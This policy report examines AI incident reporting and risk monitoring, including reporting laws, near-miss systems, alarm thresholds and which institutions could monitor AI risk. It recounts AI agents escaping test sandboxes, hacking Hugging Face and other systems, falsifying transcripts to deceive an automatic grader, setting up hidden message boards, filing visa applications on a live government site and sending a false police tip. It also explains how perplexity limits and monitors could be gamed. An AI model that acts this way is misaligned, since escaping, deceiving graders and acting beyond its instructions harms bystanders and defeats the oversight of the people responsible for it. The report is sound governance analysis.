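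The two explanations are compatible, but testing them requires different evidence. Investigators need transcripts to learn why the agents attacked, and alerts, internal messages and records of decisions to learn why nobody stopped them. METR saw a large share of the transcripts but had agreed not to assess OpenAI's response, so there is much less independent evidence about the company's conduct.

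### Slow to find, slow to tell

Other incidents came to light that autumn. After discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government. It then did so by emailing a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

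An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live US State Department website after the practice form it had been told to fill in failed to load. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications, and its systems were not compromised.

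Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, whereas in the Medicare case OpenAI knew and kept quiet for a month.

If the clock starts when a company discovers an incident, a reporting deadline can shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure. The International Health Regulations have a similar weakness, because a government's 24 hours to notify WHO begin only after it has assessed an outbreak. A company that seldom searches its own records will have little to report. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly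 found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

### What news databases can catch

The best-known public records of AI incidents draw on published reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose software searches news from around the world. The software groups articles about the same event and sorts events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, relies more on people, who submit published accounts for editors to check.

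These databases are good at recording harm that reaches the public, such as a fraud using a cloned voice, a driverless taxi crash or a lawyer citing court cases that a chatbot invented. They can show that a type of fraud is spreading from country to country, much as ProMED can find an outbreak that a health ministry has missed. But the number of entries also depends on what journalists find interesting, so a rise may reflect more coverage rather than more harm.

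A news search could not have found the Hugging Face breach before Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and even then it would not have found OpenAI's name. It would have missed the first visa application for about five months. Some internal events never reach the news because they harm nobody outside the company and nobody inside is required to disclose them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raises the question of how often models have misbehaved at companies that chose not to disclose it. Public databases cannot answer that, since an empty record may mean that nothing happened or that a company did not disclose what did.

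Developers also do not see all use of their models, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending records back. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover businesses that deploy models as well as those that train them.

### What counts as an incident in law

Governments can require companies to report what news searches miss. The rules that exist have short deadlines but mostly narrow definitions.

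| Rule | Deadline | What a developer must report | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | No, according to a state official |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, from 2027 | Essentially the same | Probably not, and the law was not in force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, from 2027 | Essentially the same | Probably not, and the law was not in force |
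| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Immediately | Incidents involving a company's models | It came before the demand |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

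1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

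SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The law covers only certain causes, including help with making weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. That clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED reports that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. METR found that agents had tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected an automatic grader to read them. Whether this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe is debatable. Jonathan Snow,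 a state emergency official, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", but METR published its findings on the falsified transcripts only on 26 August.

New York and Illinois shorten the deadline but largely keep the definition. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by AI agents has clearly met that definition so far. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. According to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026), none of the three states' laws specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could report on time and then delete the transcripts that investigators would need.

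The EU's Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
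- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, although the Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was, but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web adds that the reporting duty may not cover the internal research model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on public sale but accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

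OpenAI reported the breach anyway, and the AI Office judged the information insufficient. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Unlike a news database, the AI Office can at least ask companies follow-up questions.

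In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes by AI agents. On 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, Axios reported that a White House task force had made reporting mandatory. According to Aydogan's summary, the task force called reporting a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The demand covered incidents involving a company's models in general, without a precise legal definition.

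Within days, three federal agencies supplied the most useful definition of a control incident, but they put it in voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that, under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server, discovered on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, probably does too.

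SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) also lets California designate a federal rule or guidance document as a substitute for state reporting if its reporting standards are at least as strict, even if companies then report nothing to the state.

### Near misses and the fear of lawsuits

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In September 2026 GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommended that governments:

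1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly;
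7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would close the most obvious gap, because OpenAI's earliest warnings came from training and evaluation. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify.

Near misses are also useful because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose the industry has four serious incidents one year and eight the next. Even if the underlying rate has not changed, there is about a 5 per cent chance of a count that high, so the rise is weak evidence that the rate has gone up. If near misses are thirty times as common and rise from 120 to 240, chance is not a plausible explanation. More candid reporting might still explain the rise, so regulators would have to check whether companies were having more near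 misses or reporting a larger share of them.

Airlines learned the value of sharing near misses from a crash. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. AI companies may be in a similar position, since METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

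The American government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received about two million reports.

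AI companies have similar reasons to fear being candid. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings in August. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's attorney general might have sued without that account, but other companies' lawyers will notice that the lawsuit came after it.

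The model of a government hiding an outbreak can be adapted to a company. Leaving aside any direct benefit from reporting, the company does better by coming forward if

q × (R + P) > s × R

As before, R is the loss from disclosure, q is the chance that the event is discovered anyway, and P is the extra loss from having hidden it. The new term, s, is the share of R that remains under a safe harbour. Without one, s is 1.

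Suppose a company loses $100 million (R) if an incident becomes known, and pays a further $50 million (P) if it concealed the incident. If an outside victim has already noticed something, the probability of discovery (q) might be 0.7. The expected cost of silence is then $105 million, which is more than the $100 million cost of reporting, so the company reports even without a safe harbour. For an event entirely inside the company, q might be 0.05, which reduces the expected cost of silence to $7.5 million. A safe harbour that removed 80 per cent of the loss from reporting would still leave reporting more expensive than silence, at $20 million. The company would report if the penalty for concealment also rose to $350 million, because the expected cost of silence would then be $22.5 million.

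In this example, protecting companies that report works only if those that don't report face a serious penalty. California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation would add just $50,000 to the expected cost of hiding the internal event. Regular audits would help by raising q.

Aviation's confidentiality is also hard to copy. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so removing a name and a flight number usually protects the person who reports. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Individual employees might be easier to protect. California's SB 53 keeps reports from companies and employees out of public records requests, but the governor and legislators can see them, sometimes with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish a summary report starting in 2027.

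A safe harbour should not deprive victims of compensation. Tucker and colleagues' argument for corporate liability is strongest here, because Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. Aviation handles this by treating accidents separately from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently. Courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in damages suits, but victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. A similar system for AI could waive fines for promptly reported near misses and require independent investigations when outsiders are harmed.

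### A trend without an incident

Some dangers develop without any incident to report. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, governments may have less time to respond to each new capability. Outsiders can compare released models, but most of the evidence about why newer models are better is inside the companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used internal data that Anthropic provided. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

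If the pace of progress doubled, there would be half as much warning time. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, would equal about two months of progress instead of four. The estimate does not apply directly to that index, or to poorly defined work such as choosing which research problem to pursue. Even so, an annual inspection of a company progressing this quickly would soon be out of date.

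Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. The concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, whereas the CTBTO's members can check its analysis against the raw data.

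California has a reporting requirement that might reveal such a trend. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The companies write these summaries, which are confidential. METR reached its estimate by examining Anthropic's data itself, but no law obliges the company to let it do so again.

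## When should a measurement raise an alarm?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled also matters because the company's own safety policy calls for extra precautions at that level. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more later.

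NASA's rule for asteroid warnings specifies the quantity (the probability of impact), the level that triggers a warning (1 per cent), who decides, who is told and what happens next. An alert threshold needs all five set in advance, because people who have to act on a measurement will find reasons to question it once it arrives. Pausing an AI training run costs money and may let a rival get ahead, so a company that picks the level after seeing the result will probably pick one it has not reached.

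### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. One is for Anthropic to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and it does not think its newest model is close. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress, because engineers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

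The condition about AI's contribution guards against false alarms when progress speeds up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. That increase would almost have crossed a threshold based on speed alone, although AI was probably doing little of the research. But the condition also makes the threshold harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been in the same year without AI assistants.

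METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimates of how much progress had sped up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. If a company fixes the alarm level but not the method of calculation, its analysts can largely decide whether to raise the alarm.

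METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about an earlier measurement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its public risk report in August, but called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning should come before the danger. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. METR's May review (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use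 provided little evidence about overall risk.

Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this, and there is a good reason to do it. If it takes six months of new models to confirm that the rate of progress has doubled, the company has by then made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. In the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

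The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the decision. An asteroid warning is also a forecast, but anyone with the observations can recalculate the orbit. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

Crossing the threshold also triggers rather little, and none of the planned steps is a pause. Zinner describes Anthropic's plan to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and misconduct by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models follow human intentions, and risk reports with outside review. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

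### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest level of dangerous ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group. They committed to halt development of a Critical model until they had specified suitable safeguards.

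OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical but released them with safeguards. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. For GPT-6 Astra, he lists monitoring of all the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and a mandatory alignment test before wider use inside the company. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, but it did so because an agent had escaped from a training environment.

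Outsiders could check this rating more easily than Anthropic's, because a tester can observe a break-in within hours and does not have to estimate what would have happened without AI. Britain's AI Security Institute concluded that the models' success on its Zero Energy range supported the rating. But the institute published its result on 1 December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, and its access depended on OpenAI's consent. It also checked only the rating, and OpenAI still largely judges for itself whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that dangerous.

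### A limit measured in perplexity

A company that stops at its own threshold may lose ground to one that does not. To address this, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

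The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token:

perplexity = exp[ −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ ]

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example.

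A small change in a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, can accompany a large change in its ability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's abilities grow out of learning to predict a very large body of text. On 22 November he published the company's scores on a set of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, and a rise from 37 to 47 per cent in the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

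Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line to OpenAI's figures that falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best loss at the earlier rate, but would take about four months at the new one, which is hardly enough time to negotiate the safeguards.

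Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify where the limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They have so far proposed only the quantity to measure, which is one of the five things a threshold must fix in advance.

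### Objections from Kaplan and others

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees problems with using loss as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

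A limit on perplexity would have missed the progress between some of OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 also had roughly the same loss and scored 149. If Anthropic's index has about the same scale as Epoch AI's, on which the best score has risen by some 14 points a year, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent a year and a half of progress.

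Kaplan also expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. For example, OpenAI's agents were sometimes rewarded in training for exploiting their environment.

Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. A developer could also use a subtler method, such as training a model with a loss of 0.76 to give the correct token a probability of one in a million in 1 per cent of cases. The loss would rise to 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8, or 0.89, which is close to GPT-4o's. The developer could later undo the change.

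Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities. They warn that it may still be unclear what counts as cheating, for example when a company changes how it divides text into tokens. Companies currently measure loss on their own private code, so their figures can't be compared. This worries Larsen and colleagues less, because they think a third party could easily prepare a common test set.

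They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit, so capabilities could jump if it were lifted or a company broke it. They still support a limit with an outside adjudicator, because it would gain time and negotiators could tighten it later. That seems right for a first agreement, but perplexity looks better suited to an early alarm than to a limit. Companies have little reason to distort the measure until it constrains them, and a sudden change in one company's trend is informative even if nobody can compare it with another's.

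### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose it examines 200 signals a year, of which 2 are dangerous. It detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the others:

- real alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9
- share of alarms that are real: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) = 15 per cent

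The monitor would raise about 12 alarms a year, roughly 10 of them false. The table compares some ways to improve the monitor.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% | 0.2 |
| Perfect detection | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% | 0 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% | 0.2 |
| Second check, equally accurate | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% | 0.4 |

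Perfect detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while a second check raises it to about three quarters. But the second check also doubles the number of dangers the monitor misses. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. This may not be true of two tests of an AI model's behaviour, because a model that recognises one as a test may also recognise the other.

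Whether a 15 per cent chance of real danger justifies a response depends on what the response costs. If officials respond to every alarm, they respond about 6.5 times for each real danger, so the loss they prevent when the danger is real must be at least 6.5 times the cost of one response. An extra week of testing would probably meet that standard, but stopping a company's training for three months might not.

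False alarms also do harm later, because people learn to ignore warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

Graded alarm levels reduce the harm from both false alarms and delayed responses. An institution monitoring AI might respond to a first alarm by repeating the test, tell regulators only if the second result agreed, and call for a pause only after outside experts had examined the evidence. Most false alarms would end at the first step. Astronomers' public scale for asteroids is similar. WHO, by contrast, had a single formal level of emergency in 2014, when its officials hesitated over Ebola. More levels would let officials act before they were sure, though they would not prevent every such hesitation.

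Publishing every revision also helps. When the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and then fell sharply, astronomers could point to the new observations behind each change, so the all-clear did not look like an admission of error. Anthropic moved from "less than 2" in August to "met" in November without publishing the figures that would explain the change.

Published revisions also let outsiders test the monitor's accuracy. If it gives each of 100 alarms a 15 per cent chance of danger, about 15 should turn out to be real. But at 12 alarms a year, collecting 100 would take more than eight years, and AI would have changed a great deal by then.

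### Warning without a background rate

The false-alarm calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 2 signals in 200 are dangerous. If the true number is 20, then 67 per cent of alarms are real. If it is 0.2, or one every five years, only about 2 per cent are. Nobody knows which of these three numbers is closest to the truth for AI.

Astronomers avoid this problem because they can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth and compare a new threat with that background rate, as the Palermo scale does. AI has caused no catastrophe on a comparable scale, and its history is too short to show much about how likely one is. The four years since ChatGPT's release have passed without a catastrophe, but at 95 per cent confidence that record is consistent with a yearly chance as high as 53 per cent. Even this weak bound assumes that the models of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026.

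Expert forecasts, the obvious substitute, differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 0.38 per cent.

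Hubinger's 10 per cent works out at about 1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly, and the superforecasters' figure at about 0.005 per cent. If a monitor warned of a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe in the next year, the warning would roughly match the background risk by Hubinger's estimate and score about 0 on a scale like Palermo. By the superforecasters' estimate, it would be about 200 times the background and score +2.3. The comparison is crude, because the forecasts date from different years and the risk may not be spread evenly, but a more careful calculation would not close a gap this wide.

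The superforecasters' record in other fields does not settle who is right. In the same tournament they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Hubinger and his colleagues see more of the technology than outsiders do, but people who already worried about AI may be more likely to take jobs in alignment research.

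Forecasts are more useful for events that happen often enough to test them. A monitor could ask forecasters how likely a new model is to break into a given practice network within six months, or how many agents will escape their test environments in the next quarter, and then give more weight to those who had been right. It could also compare each signal with its own past values, as volcanologists do when they look for tremors unusual for a particular volcano. A rise in escapes per million agent runs would be a reason to investigate further, though it would not show how close a catastrophe was. Developers hold most of the records needed to count the escapes.

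## Which institution could run AI risk monitoring?

To count how often AI agents escape, an institution would need to see developers' records and employ staff who can interpret them. It would also need the independence to publish unwelcome results, the legal power to compel companies that refuse to cooperate, a secure budget, and some reach beyond its own country. Several bodies have some of these, but none has all six.

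### The American centre

Most leading developers are American, so the national centre closest to them is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Companies have voluntarily shared details of their models with it.

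CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. METR's investigation of a single incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, or about 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual funding.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

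In October the White House moved to take closer control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials at the centre would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

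Critics of the move fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Its defenders expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that the change was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The defenders have a point, because warnings need to reach people who can act on them. But putting senior officials between analysts and the public is risky. Canada's GPHIN stopped issuing international alerts after managers began requiring approval for them.

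More money and new publications would support the defenders' account. By early November there was no sign of either, which fits the critics' account better. But a month is a short time, and the reports had stopped before October. In September, President Trump also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

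### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but didn't say over what period. No other public body has published tests as demanding as the Zero Energy cyber range.

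The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and it still needs companies' permission to examine their unreleased models. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but he did not announce a duty to cooperate.

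The British government also wants support from the companies it tests. The Treasury's October package included a laboratory for detecting biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. A minister might hesitate to publish a test result that offended both companies, though nothing suggests that this support has softened any result.

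On 29 November, the AI Security Institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other governments.

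The warning therefore took a day to get from the specialists to the prime minister and the public. But METR had published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic 24 days earlier, so part of the evidence was already public. The institute added its authority and its access to the prime minister.

### Europe's legal powers

The EU AI Office can compel companies to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the three powers it gained on 2 August 2026:

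1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the Act's own panel of scientific experts issues an alert about a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

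The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3 per cent at more than €9 billion.

The office has far fewer people than this work requires. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For now, Britain has a larger technical team than the EU but lacks the EU's power to compel access.

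The European Commission also prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). By mid-October, Euronews was calling the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

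On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach four and a half months earlier. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. That pace may suit a legal case that has to hold up in court, but a warning service would need to act within days.

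The power to fine can also make companies less candid, which is why American pilots report near misses to NASA and not to their regulator. A developer's lawyers will probably review every answer before it goes to the AI Office. The EU could keep the right to demand information but have companies send near-miss reports to a separate team that has no part in penalties.

### International bodies: who measures and who summarises

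The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The General Assembly appoints its 40 experts for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel synthesises existing research and covers only non-military AI. It produces an annual report and shorter briefs, but runs no tests and has no right to see developers' records.

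The panel has a mandate but no secure budget or supply of data. The UN supports it from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations can also donate, and the UN must make their donations public. During the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel.

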